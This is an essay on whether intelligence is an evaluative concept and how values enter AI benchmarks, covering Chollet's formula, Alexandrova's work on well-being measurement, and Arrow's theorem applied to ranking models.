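In *Shapelessness in Context*, the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen quotes examples that other writers have used to support McDowell. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a friend off a guest list by mistake. A painful spinal tap is not cruel, so the outsider can't identify cruelty by the amount of pain. Refusing a child chocolate might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate anyway. Further facts could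 keep reversing the verdict indefinitely.

Even if the outsider is bound to fail, description and judgement may still be separable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed an analysis of "distributively just" that separates them. Roughly, a just distribution is good and has certain features, which the analysis doesn't name, that make any distribution with them good. The outsider can understand the whole analysis and still be unable to pick out the just distributions, because that requires knowing which features make a distribution good.

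One could analyse intelligence in the same way. An intelligent system does well at certain kinds of mental task, and those kinds are worth being able to do. The analysis doesn't specify the kinds, and specifying them amounts to choosing a task weighting. So to show that values enter into the measurement of intelligence, it would be enough to show that people can't specify the kinds without deciding which abilities are worth having. One would not have to show that description and judgement are inseparable.

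### What shapelessness would mean for a formula

A stronger thesis, called shapelessness, is that the things a thick term covers have no neutral similarity, not even one that scientists might discover later. People used the word "water" long before chemists found that all water is H₂O. If cruelty is shapeless, no comparable discovery about cruelty is possible.

A formula for intelligence is the kind of neutral rule that the thesis excludes. It takes in test scores, program lengths or probabilities and returns a number, and a person can apply it without valuing anything. If intelligence is shapeless, no formula, however long, would correctly rank all possible systems by intelligence. A formula could match our judgements about any finite list of systems by including those judgements, but it would be wrong about some other possible system, and someone who knew only the formula could not tell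 which.

Choi's formula for intelligence density assigns almost the same score to a calculator that gets every product wrong as to one that works. We notice the mistake because we know what a calculator is for, which the formula leaves out. The failure of one formula does not show that all of them must fail.

The thesis that value concepts are shapeless has little support. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he saw anyone explicitly defend was that value concepts may, for all we know, be shapeless. He also argues that shapelessness would not be special to value concepts. There may be no way to say what all painful things have in common without using the word "painful", which is not an evaluative term. Biologists who study the form of organisms may have a similar problem. Removing a gene sometimes makes no difference to how a body part develops,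 while removing a few cells disrupts it, so a description in terms of genes alone might never pick out the right structures. So failing to find a satisfactory formula for intelligence would not prove that the concept is evaluative.

Väyrynen's most useful point for measuring intelligence is that context can settle the standard for an evaluative term. People disagree about whether originality, clarity, rigour or insight makes a good philosopher, but a particular hiring committee may settle which qualities it wants and how much each one counts. Väyrynen sees no reason why the people who are clearly good philosophers by that standard shouldn't have something in common that one can state neutrally, namely that they have those qualities to the required degree, with those weights. Likewise, once someone has fixed a list of tasks and their weights, a formula can rank systems. Shapelessness is then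 no obstacle, but the weights still need to be justified.

### From praise to measurement

The argument that intelligence is a thick concept appears in most detail in a paper on IQ tests and AI benchmarks by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*. It concerns intelligence as a matter of degree, as in "she is more intelligent than he is", and not the sense in which people ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets. The argument has roughly five steps:

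1. "Intelligent" is a term of praise that also describes what a person or machine can do.
2. A concept that evaluates and describes at once is thick, so intelligence is a thick concept.
3. What falls under a thick concept depends partly on values. In the case of intelligence, values help to determine which abilities count.
4. Anyone who designs a test has to decide which abilities count, because they must choose tasks, weight them, and say what would show that the test works.
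5. Measures of intelligence therefore embed values, even when they look purely technical.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They add that AGI is a technology people hope to build, so a definition of it is partly a view about what is worth building.

Health is a helpful comparison for the third step. The World Health Organization defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A doctor who thinks of health as the absence of disease could agree with the organisation on all the facts about a lonely patient and still disagree about whether the patient is healthy.

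Definitions of AGI differ in similar ways. Some leave out physical tasks, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. Legg and Hutter measure success at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, so a machine whose only goal was making paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They think the choice depends on whether we want machines that simply obey or can question what we ask of them.

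One way to avoid these disputes is to study only the general factor in test scores. The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham recommend this because they regard the factor's boundaries as a matter of "statistical observation". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that researchers are also interested in narrower abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how to divide them up. They add that statistics can't show why the general factor matters. Researchers usually explain its importance by pointing to outcomes that IQ scores predict, such as good health, which matter because people value them. This second reply is weaker than it looks. A stove's temperature predicts burns, which people want to avoid, but that temperature doesn't depend on anyone's values.

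### Whether approval is part of the meaning

The second step requires that evaluation be part of the concept of intelligence itself. The fact that people use "intelligent" as praise is not enough to show this. People also use "athletic" and "chocolatey" as praise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes these as non-evaluative terms that often have an evaluative use.

Väyrynen doubts this even for standard examples of thick concepts, such as cruelty and chastity. He thinks the evaluation comes from how people use the words. Listeners know that speakers who call someone chaste usually approve of sexual restraint, so they assume this approval unless something suggests otherwise.

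Some evidence for this comes from people who reject the morality behind a word. Someone who sees no merit in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. The approval is still conveyed when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, which we wouldn't expect if it were part of what the original sentence asserts. Similarly, "I don't regret joining the party" and "Do you regret joining the party?" both presuppose that somebody joined.

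People can also set the usual evaluation aside. Someone might complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and say they hope next year's will be. Here "lewd" seems to have its ordinary meaning without the disapproval.

There is also evidence against this view. Calling an act cruel but not bad in any way sounds contradictory. In a survey published in 2021, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found that people object to such statements, though less for positive words like "friendly" and "courageous" than for negative ones like "rude" and "selfish". "Intelligent" is a positive word, so the approval it conveys should be comparatively easy to cancel.

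The word "intelligent" seems to require success of some kind, but not approval of the person or the results. It is natural to say that a fraud was the work of a highly intelligent man and that everyone would have been better off if he had been stupid. It would be much odder to say that he was highly intelligent but did badly at everything that takes thought.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can accept this, because their account of evaluation includes success and failure as well as praise and blame. On that account, intelligence is thick even if Väyrynen is right about approval. But so is the ability to play chess, since being good at chess means succeeding at it. The rules of chess determine who wins, and people with very different values can calculate the same rating from the same games. A concept can therefore involve a standard of success without creating any dispute about values, so the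 third step needs a reason to think the standard for intelligence is different.

### Strength, sharpness and the missing list of tasks

"Strong" and "sharp" are words of praise, and strength and sharpness can be measured. An engineer can record the force a person exerts on a handle, or the force it takes to cut a standard thread with a blade. We measure sharpness because we want sharp knives, but our interest doesn't affect the reading. If intelligence were like this, the argument would fail at its third step.

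A defender of the argument can reply that nearly everyone agrees on which tasks show strength or sharpness. A sharp blade cuts easily, and a strong person can lift, push or pull heavy things. There is no such agreement about intelligence. It might include proving theorems, comforting a friend, finding a way through a forest or telling when someone is lying, and different people would give these different weights.

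This difference is important, but strength has a small version of the same problem. A competitive powerlifter's total is the sum of three lifts. Suppose two lifters have these results, in kilograms.

| Lifter | Squat | Bench press | Deadlift | Total | Total if the bench press counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 120 | 260 | **600** | 720 |
| B | 200 | 160 | 230 | 590 | **750** |

Who is stronger overall depends on how we weight different kinds of strength, but few people would conclude that strength is an evaluative concept. Väyrynen makes a similar point about pain. Whether a brief, intense pain is more painful than a long, mild one depends on how much intensity counts compared with duration, and different contexts may call for different answers. The need for weights shows that a concept has several dimensions, not that values have to supply the weights.

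Better evidence comes from the reasons people give for their choices. *Levels of AGI*, one of the frameworks that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine, begins with the modest aim of providing a common language for comparing systems, but it then rejects purely economic definitions because people value other things besides money. It also rejects a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, partly because such a test might create "alignment risks", the risks of machines pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. These reasons concern what would be good or bad for people, whereas nobody argues that a test of strength should leave out punching because strong punchers are dangerous.

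So values shape at least some definitions of machine intelligence, including one intended to avoid them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the stronger claim that definitions of AGI always depend on assumptions about what is valuable to someone, which a few examples can't establish. Legg and Hutter's formula is the obvious test case, since it weights tasks by simplicity, regardless of what people want. It still involves choices that mathematics does not settle, such as the reference machine, but an arbitrary choice is not necessarily a value judgement, since someone could pick the reference machine by tossing a coin without expressing a view about what matters.

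Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li would probably answer that using the result is a value judgement even if the coin toss was not. A laboratory that spends money on raising a score is treating the tasks behind the score as worth doing. That seems right, but it is a claim about how people use a measure, and it leaves open whether the measure itself could be natural.

### How much it means to say that a measure embeds values

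Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" to mean any views about which actions or outcomes are more worth pursuing. Values in this broad sense enter into all science. A biologist who counts beetles in a wood, for example, has decided that beetles are worth counting. If the argument's conclusion meant only this, it would be true, but no more so of intelligence than of anything else scientists study.

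However, two biologists who disagree about the importance of beetles will still get the same count, but two people who disagree about the importance of mathematics and conversation may rank the same AI systems in opposite orders from the same test results. In the second case, the difference in values changes the answer as well as the choice of question. This conclusion relies much more on the fourth step than on the first two. Even if "intelligent" were as neutral a word as "tall", test designers would still have to choose tasks and weights.

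Designers often choose a test's tasks without explaining why. SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, averages the results of eight tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a complaint that these tasks seem to have been chosen because they were convenient and came to mind. But another test, HELM, includes detecting toxic language, and its designers openly present their choice of tasks as a judgement about what matters to society.

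Values may also affect how much evidence a measure needs. According to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence one should demand before relying on a claim. A school that uses a test to decide which children get extra help should require better evidence that the test works than a magazine that prints it as a puzzle. This is a reason to be more careful about accepting a result, but it does not change the result.

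Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that values should inform the choice of tasks and the standards for judging a test, but that once these are set, only truth and evidence should decide what the research has found. A laboratory that dislikes its model's score may argue for a different test, but it may not change the results. People who think a weighting is bad can therefore still agree with everyone else on how a system did under it.

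### What the history of intelligence can show

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) examines how people have used the concept of intelligence and argues mainly that they have used it to justify power. Aristotle argued that people with the capacity to reason should rule, and that someone without it "is a slave by nature". European writers returned to this idea during the colonial period to justify taking over lands whose inhabitants they considered mentally inferior.

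By the nineteenth century, scientists were looking for numbers to support such rankings. They first measured skulls, but the results did not support the theory. Francis Galton then tried to measure mental ability more directly. He published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and coined the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the human stock by selective breeding. In 1916 the psychologist Lewis Terman, who supported eugenics, published an expanded version of Alfred Binet's French intelligence test. Terman predicted that research would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank racial groups. His work contributed to stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

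This history leaves little doubt that "intelligent" has been a powerful term of praise, which supports the first step of the argument. It is much weaker evidence that the concept itself is evaluative. Skull size served the same political purpose, yet the volume of a skull is about as neutral as a quantity can be. People's misuse of a measurement doesn't make the thing they measured evaluative, and Cave does not claim that it does. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and grants that misuse by some people "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise".

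Some of Cave's evidence even fits Väyrynen's view better than the view that evaluation is part of the concept. For much of the Christian era, Europeans valued piety above mental ability, and in the eighteenth century they considered hard work and frugality the most important qualities. People could evidently recognise mental ability without ranking it so highly, which suggests that the ability and the value placed on it are at least partly separate. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because earlier writers may have had a somewhat different ability in mind when they spoke of reason or wit.

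The history of intelligence testing matters more where it affected the content of the tests. Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who were far enough behind to need special education, so it made sense to choose tasks related to schoolwork. Someone looking for good sailors or midwives would have chosen other tasks. Binet's purpose involved no misuse, but it helped determine what later generations measured as intelligence.

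A test can also help create the evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a school gives its best teachers to the children with the highest IQ scores. Those children will probably do better in later life, and the test will appear to have predicted their success even if the teaching caused it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suspect something similar happens in AI. By the count they cite, seven of the eight tasks in one version of the GLUE language test involved matching sequences of text. This may have encouraged researchers to invest in transformers, which are particularly good with sequences and are the type of neural network behind today's language models. They present this as a possibility, and nobody can go back and use different benchmarks to check it. But if they are right, a type of system succeeds on a test partly because of earlier choices about what to test.

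### Replacing the everyday concept

Even if the everyday concept of intelligence is thoroughly evaluative, scientists don't have to keep it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves science better. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells his example of the concept of a fish. People once used the word for most animals that live in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes sea mammals. Carnap judged such a replacement by whether it was satisfactory, and more so than the alternatives, and did not think it made sense to ask whether it was correct.

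He proposed four criteria for answering it:

- **Similarity:** people should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would fail this test.
- **Exactness:** the rules for using the concept should be precise. Chen rejects a dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well" because both parts are vague.
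- **Fruitfulness:** the concept should be "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", such as scientific laws.
- **Simplicity:** the concept should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

Chen applies these criteria to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that suits both people and machines. The definitions equate intelligence with performance on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, or predicting. Chen thinks prediction comes closest, but that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to actions and benefits. Chen therefore proposes the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

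Explication is a good answer to anyone who argues directly from the everyday meaning of the word to the content of a scientific measure. A scientist may give the word a new meaning, as zoologists did with "fish". But Chen's proposal still needs weights. Suppose one system predicts the weather well and share prices badly, and another does the opposite. The definition can't be used to rank them until someone decides how much each kind of prediction counts. The word "benefit" raises the same difficulty. If a program's accurate predictions make its owner rich and its other users poor, how much benefit it has produced depends on whose gains and losses one counts.

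Choosing a definition also requires weighing the four criteria against one another. Legg and Hutter's formula is very exact and has led to many theorems, but nobody can calculate its scores. IQ tests produce scores easily, but psychologists designed them for people. Someone who cares most about exactness and someone who cares most about practical testing could apply the same criteria and choose different definitions. Chen wants the comparison to go beyond mere "preference", and the criteria help because they rule out running speed as a definition for everyone, but they don't eliminate preference altogether.

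### Fruitful for what purpose

A natural measure would depend most on the criterion of fruitfulness, and Carnap's fish example suggests that fruitfulness is relative to a purpose. A zoologist wants general statements about anatomy and ancestry, and many more of these hold for *Piscis* than for everything that swims in the sea. An official who issues licences for hunting sea animals might find the older concept, which includes all of these swimming animals, more useful because whales and cod both need protection from ships.

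Fruitfulness still depends on facts, not just on taste. The zoologist's purpose determines the question, but facts about animals, such as whether they breathe through lungs or gills, determine which concept answers it better. Sometimes a single concept also serves nearly everyone. Temperature is useful to cooks, doctors and engineers, despite their very different purposes, and Carnap mentions its explanation by the motion of molecules, which connects it with many other parts of physics. If one exact concept of intelligence proved equally useful to teachers, employers, psychologists and AI developers, there would be a strong case for calling it natural, whatever values first led people to look for it.

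Carnap's work on probability is an example of the other possible outcome. He found that people used the word for two things. One is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, as when a doctor says a patient probably has malaria. The other is how often something happens in the long run, as when half of all coin tosses come up heads. He thought both were worth defining exactly, and that no broader concept could cover them.

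Nobody yet knows which example intelligence will resemble. Chen admits that only future research can show whether a definition is fruitful. The general factor in benchmark scores is some evidence for a single useful concept. But the leading models differ in their strengths in mathematics and software engineering, which suggests that one number leaves out information that matters for particular purposes.

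Chen would prefer a single concept for people and machines, because using the same word for two different things causes misunderstandings. But a technical definition that keeps the name "intelligence" can also mislead. Cave quotes a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Readers who think of intelligence this way will see much more praise in a high score than the definition supports. If different purposes turn out to need different concepts, separate names would prevent both kinds of confusion. Anyone who still wanted a single ranking would then have to decide how much each purpose counts.

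## Setting weights by what people value

Even if values must determine how much each purpose counts, some ways of choosing the weights are better than others. A company could choose weights that raise its own product's score, while a health service could ask patients and nurses which tasks matter to them. Both sets of weights would depend on values, but few people would trust them equally. Researchers who measure well-being have faced this problem for decades, and philosophers have proposed rules for them that might also suit measures of machine intelligence.

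### Claims that mix facts and values

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. A researcher can time the journeys, but has to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well in general. Psychologists use all three definitions. "Training on more code makes language models more intelligent" is also a mixed claim if the tests of intelligence include certain tasks because somebody thinks they are worth doing.

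Values also help scientists decide what to study and how to treat their subjects, but in a mixed claim they limit what researchers can find. Researchers who measure well-being by asking about life satisfaction can't discover that someone who complains constantly is doing well. Similarly, a benchmark that gives no weight to practical tasks can't show that a system's practical skill makes it intelligent.

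The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid the value judgement. He distinguished endorsing an ideal from estimating how far something meets it, and wanted science to do only the second. Scientists could then make conditional claims without anyone having to accept the condition. A researcher could say that if well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes lower it. Similarly, a benchmark's designers could say that if intelligence is the average of these tests with these weights, system A is more intelligent than system B.

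Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which definitions to investigate. Popular opinion is divided, and there are too many definitions to study them all, including those from traditions that equate well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers or politicians doesn't work well either, because value judgements keep coming up throughout the research. It would also waste what scientists have learned about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

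Part of this reply is weaker for AI benchmarks. A new definition of well-being often requires a new survey, but once a system's results on every task are recorded, a computer can calculate its score under a million weightings in seconds. The rest of the reply still applies, because a weighting can't include a task that nobody tested, and someone has to decide whether a correct diagnosis earns full marks if the system delivers it cruelly.

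### Three rules for mixed claims

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science but guard against two dangers. She calls the first "imposition", which happens when a measure contains a view of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject. The second is "inattention", when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgement. She quotes a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" Her three rules are meant to prevent both:

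1. State the value judgements behind a measure, and acknowledge that there are alternatives.
2. Check whether the result holds whichever of the competing values one adopts.
3. If it doesn't, let the people concerned deliberate about which values to use.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li propose something like the first rule for AI, that benchmark designers should document their values. Applying the second rule can settle a question without a debate about values, for example when one AI system leads under every proposed weighting. But the check can also fail. Alexandrova cites a study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton which found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth promotes well-being may depend on how well-being is defined.

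Alexandrova's example of the third rule is a consultation by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The final measure includes happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. She proposes going further, with discussions among scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

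The consultation also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is weighting the items. According to Alexandrova, the office settled the experts' disputes largely by including as many items as it practically could. That is a sensible way to build a list, but anyone who wants a single score must also decide, for example, how many years of life expectancy are worth a given rise in happiness.

### A measure of thriving

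In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) describe three ways to handle a thick concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term with no evaluative content, make the value judgement themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process. Alexandrova and Fabian accept the first for theoretical work far from any application, and the second when, for example, a result holds on any definition. They recommend the third for research close to policy, because whoever defines the concept gains power over other people's lives. They mention British researchers who named mental illness as the strongest influence on life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. The government could respond by making therapy a condition of unemployment benefit.

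They call their method co-production. Members of the public know what it is like to live with a problem, scholars know the theories and the statistics, and service providers know what will work in practice. All three groups help define the concept, put it on a scale and decide how to collect the data.

Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its work helped people in financial hardship to thrive. The process had four stages:

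1. A survey asked the charity's users what thriving meant to them, and 1,550 people responded.
2. A working group drew equally on people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, charity staff and academics. Its members conducted 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a preliminary theory.
3. Twelve more people with experience of hardship examined the theory at a workshop. Most of their suggestions were about its wording and presentation.
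4. A second survey asked the charity's users to endorse the result.

The project paid participants the London living wage, and the chair drew up an agreement to stop anyone dominating the discussion.

The group produced an agreed account of thriving and some possible survey questions, but it had no fully validated scale when the paper appeared. Turn2us had already found that some standard surveys were too long for people desperate for help, and that general questions about well-being hardly registered the effects of its work. The charity's various activities also needed different measures. The project is good evidence that people with very different backgrounds can agree on what matters, but much weaker evidence that they can agree on numerical weights, which they did not try to set.

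Alexandrova and Fabian accept that co-production may lower a measure's technical quality. In health research, patients sometimes say an ability is crucial to their quality of life, and statisticians then drop the question about it because the answers don't have the right statistical properties. They think dropping such questions is sometimes appropriate but hard to defend as a general policy. Alexandrova has since studied measures of economic inequality with Alessandra Basso. LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) reports that Alexandrova and Basso found tensions among four kinds of consideration in the design of measures, and concluded that researchers must compromise case by case.

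### Who would decide for AI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply Alexandrova and Fabian's argument to artificial general intelligence. Advocates of the technology expect it to affect almost everyone, but most definitions of it come from people who already have unusual influence over AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people who will live with the technology to have a real say in defining it.

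They doubt that openness about values would be enough, and cite Ahmad Elabbar's work on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Elabbar argues that publishing the value judgements behind emissions figures does little to help people who lack the expertise to work out an alternative. Publishing a benchmark's weights could do just as little to help a nurse who cannot recalculate the scores.

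Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to elected representatives and to citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue in depth. Their main question is what kinds of machine intelligence, if any, are worth building, and they don't propose a referendum on every technical question. For a benchmark, an assembly could choose the tasks and their weights. It could also decide whether to test systems alone or with people and other machines, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard as another choice about values.

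An assembly might decide that explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient should count as much as making it. Doctors and test designers would then have to work out how to grade the explanation, and the assembly would have no say in any system's score.

Deciding who should sit in the assembly is harder. Turn2us had a definite group of users, but a general measure of machine intelligence would concern people in every country, including many who never use AI. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that co-production may not suit large and diverse populations. The idea therefore seems more practical for an AI system in one hospital or school district than for a worldwide definition of intelligence.

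### Chollet's formula

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, puts values directly into a formula. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a program does at a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system that needs a million practice games to play chess well is less intelligent, on this view, than one that reaches the same standard after a hundred, if both began with the same knowledge. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

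$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\;\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\;\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks that the measure covers.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as having learned task $T$.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability.
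- $P_T$, the system's priors, is the share of a solution that the system contains before training.
- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the amount of new and relevant information the system receives during training.
- $G_{T,C}$ is generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution neither the system's starting state nor the best short rule for the training examples supplies.
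- $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching the required skill at task $T$.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true", so the shortest rule that fits might be "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Because preparing for surprises takes extra code, Chollet thinks an intelligent system should do more than find the simplest rule that fits its past experience. He measures $P$, $E$ and $G$ by program length, so the formula also needs a reference machine, and no algorithm can calculate it exactly.

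He openly builds values into the measure through the weights $\omega_T$, which express how important skill at each task is and define the measure's "subjective frame of reference". For human-like intelligence, he would place a high value on tasks that matter to people and none on tasks "irrelevant to the human experience". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that he assumes there is a single such range of human tasks. The formula also requires that a skill's value is never negative and never falls as the skill increases, so a group that wanted forging signatures to count against a system could only set that skill's value to zero.

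Suppose two systems, A and B, each learn to interpret for patients who speak another language and to find software faults. In every case, the required skill $\theta$ is 0.5 and the generalization difficulty is 0.6. Both systems are certain to reach the required skill through a single course of training.

| System | Task | Priors | Experience | Learning efficiency, $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
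| A | Interpreting | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| A | Software faults | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| B | Interpreting | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| B | Software faults | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.2 |

A clinic gives interpreting a value of 0.8 and software faults a value of 0.2. A software firm does the reverse. For the clinic, A's intelligence is $(0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)/2$, or 0.325.

| System | Clinic's values | Software firm's values | Equal values of 0.5 |
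|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.325** | 0.175 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.220 | **0.280** | 0.250 |

The clinic and the firm disagree about which system is more intelligent, even though they agree on how efficiently each one learns each task. System A scores higher whenever interpreting gets more than half of the total value.

### Combining people and combining tasks

Suppose the clinic and the firm want a joint score. Averaging their values produces a tie, so the ranking depends on whose values count for more. If each employee gets one vote and the firm is larger, B will lead. If patients vote too, A will probably lead. Averaging also assumes that a given number means the same thing to both groups. If the clinic rated tasks out of 10 and the firm out of 100, the firm's ratings would almost entirely determine the joint score.

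They could avoid comparing numbers by having each person simply rank the systems, as in some elections. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a serious drawback when there are three or more candidates. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022), which proves a similar result for machine learning, lists Arrow's four conditions. In plain language they are:

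- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

No method that produces a consistent overall ranking meets all four. Majority voting between pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks three systems X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

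The theorem also applies to benchmarks, with tasks as the voters and AI models as the candidates. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and orders models by their average rank. Model X beats model Y on three tasks and loses on two. Then someone adds model Z, which is worse than Y on every task.

| | Order on three tasks | Order on two tasks | Average rank of X | Average rank of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
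| Before Z | X, Y | Y, X | **1.4** | 1.6 |
| After Z | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | 1.8 | **1.6** |

Y now leads, although neither X nor Y has changed. This result is defensible, because Z ranks between them on two tasks, which suggests that Y leads X by a wide margin on those tasks. But it would be strange for a model to lose first place because someone tested a third model that nobody intended to use.

Real benchmarks behave similarly. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, found that the overall rankings of existing benchmarks are "highly unstable" under changes that should be irrelevant. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation for running such checks, gives adding weak models and altering a metric in ways that shouldn't matter as examples. Zhang and Hardt measured a benchmark's diversity by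 how much the order of models differs between its tasks, and its sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes affect it. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, they found a clear trade-off, with more diverse benchmarks being more sensitive.

This makes sense, because if the models rank in the same order on every task, adding another model can't change the order of the others. But it is a problem for anyone who sets weights by consulting many groups. The groups are consulted mainly because they value different things, so the benchmark they design will probably be diverse, and its ranking will then tend to be fragile.

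Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't rule out every method. Averaging scores avoids the problem with Z, because testing Z doesn't change the scores of X and Y. But the scores must be on a common scale, and the clinic's ratings out of 10 show how easily they can fail to be. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still applies when people give numbers instead of rankings, unless one person's numbers can be compared with another's.

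*Beyond Arrow* (2026) instead looks for conditions under which the impossibility disappears for benchmarks with several criteria. Economists have known some of these conditions since the 1960s. For example, with an odd number of voters and no ties, majority voting never produces a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) if every group of three candidates includes one that no voter ranks last. A benchmark might happen to meet this condition, but its designers can't count on that, and adding a new model could break it.

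Combining tasks also creates opportunities for cheating. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on a benchmark's data as a form of election manipulation. Choosing which data sets to train on is like "shift bribery", in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their rankings. With only X and Y in the five-task benchmark, Y's developer would need to overturn just one of X's three wins to beat X.

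### Usefulness, intelligence and earthquakes

Someone might object that a score with value-based weights measures how useful a system is, not how intelligent it is. Suppose a measure weights tasks by what people will pay for them, and a cheap device then makes translation almost free. An AI system whose main strength is translation would lose most of its score, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

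The philosopher Miguel Ohnesorge, in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, makes a related argument from the history of earthquake measurement. Early scales measured intensity, or how strongly an earthquake shook a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, based on signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". People in earthquake zones sent in reports, and intensity maps helped scientists locate faults and identify dangerous areas. But there was no reason to think that two steps at the bottom of the scale equalled two steps at the top, and different signs could point to different levels for the same place.

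In 1935 Charles Richter published a magnitude scale that gave each earthquake a single number, based on the size of its waves on a seismograph. Keiiti Aki's later scale is based on how far a fault slips, the area that slips, and how rigid the rock is. Magnitudes can be compared across the world, and scientists have used them to learn about the Earth's interior. But they are a poor guide to the danger in a particular town, and in the twenty-first century seismologists had to revive intensity scales for that purpose. Ohnesorge concludes that turning a vague concept into a true quantity may require scientists to set aside what the people affected care about. He adds that nobody has yet shown that a measure of well-being or mental health built around the values of those affected can pass the tests that magnitude passed.

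A score with value-based weights reflects how much a system's abilities matter to particular people, so two groups can give the same system different scores. This is not what a natural measure would capture. Calling a score "intelligence" would be misleading if its weights were simply market prices.

But a hospital choosing a system, like a town planning for earthquakes, needs information that a magnitude would not provide. Seismologists also succeeded because each earthquake has a physical source that they could measure. Nobody has found an equivalent for intelligence, though a general factor might turn out to be one. A single case from seismology can't show how often researchers will face the same conflict. Scientists could measure skill at each task as strictly as they like and let other people decide only how to combine the results.

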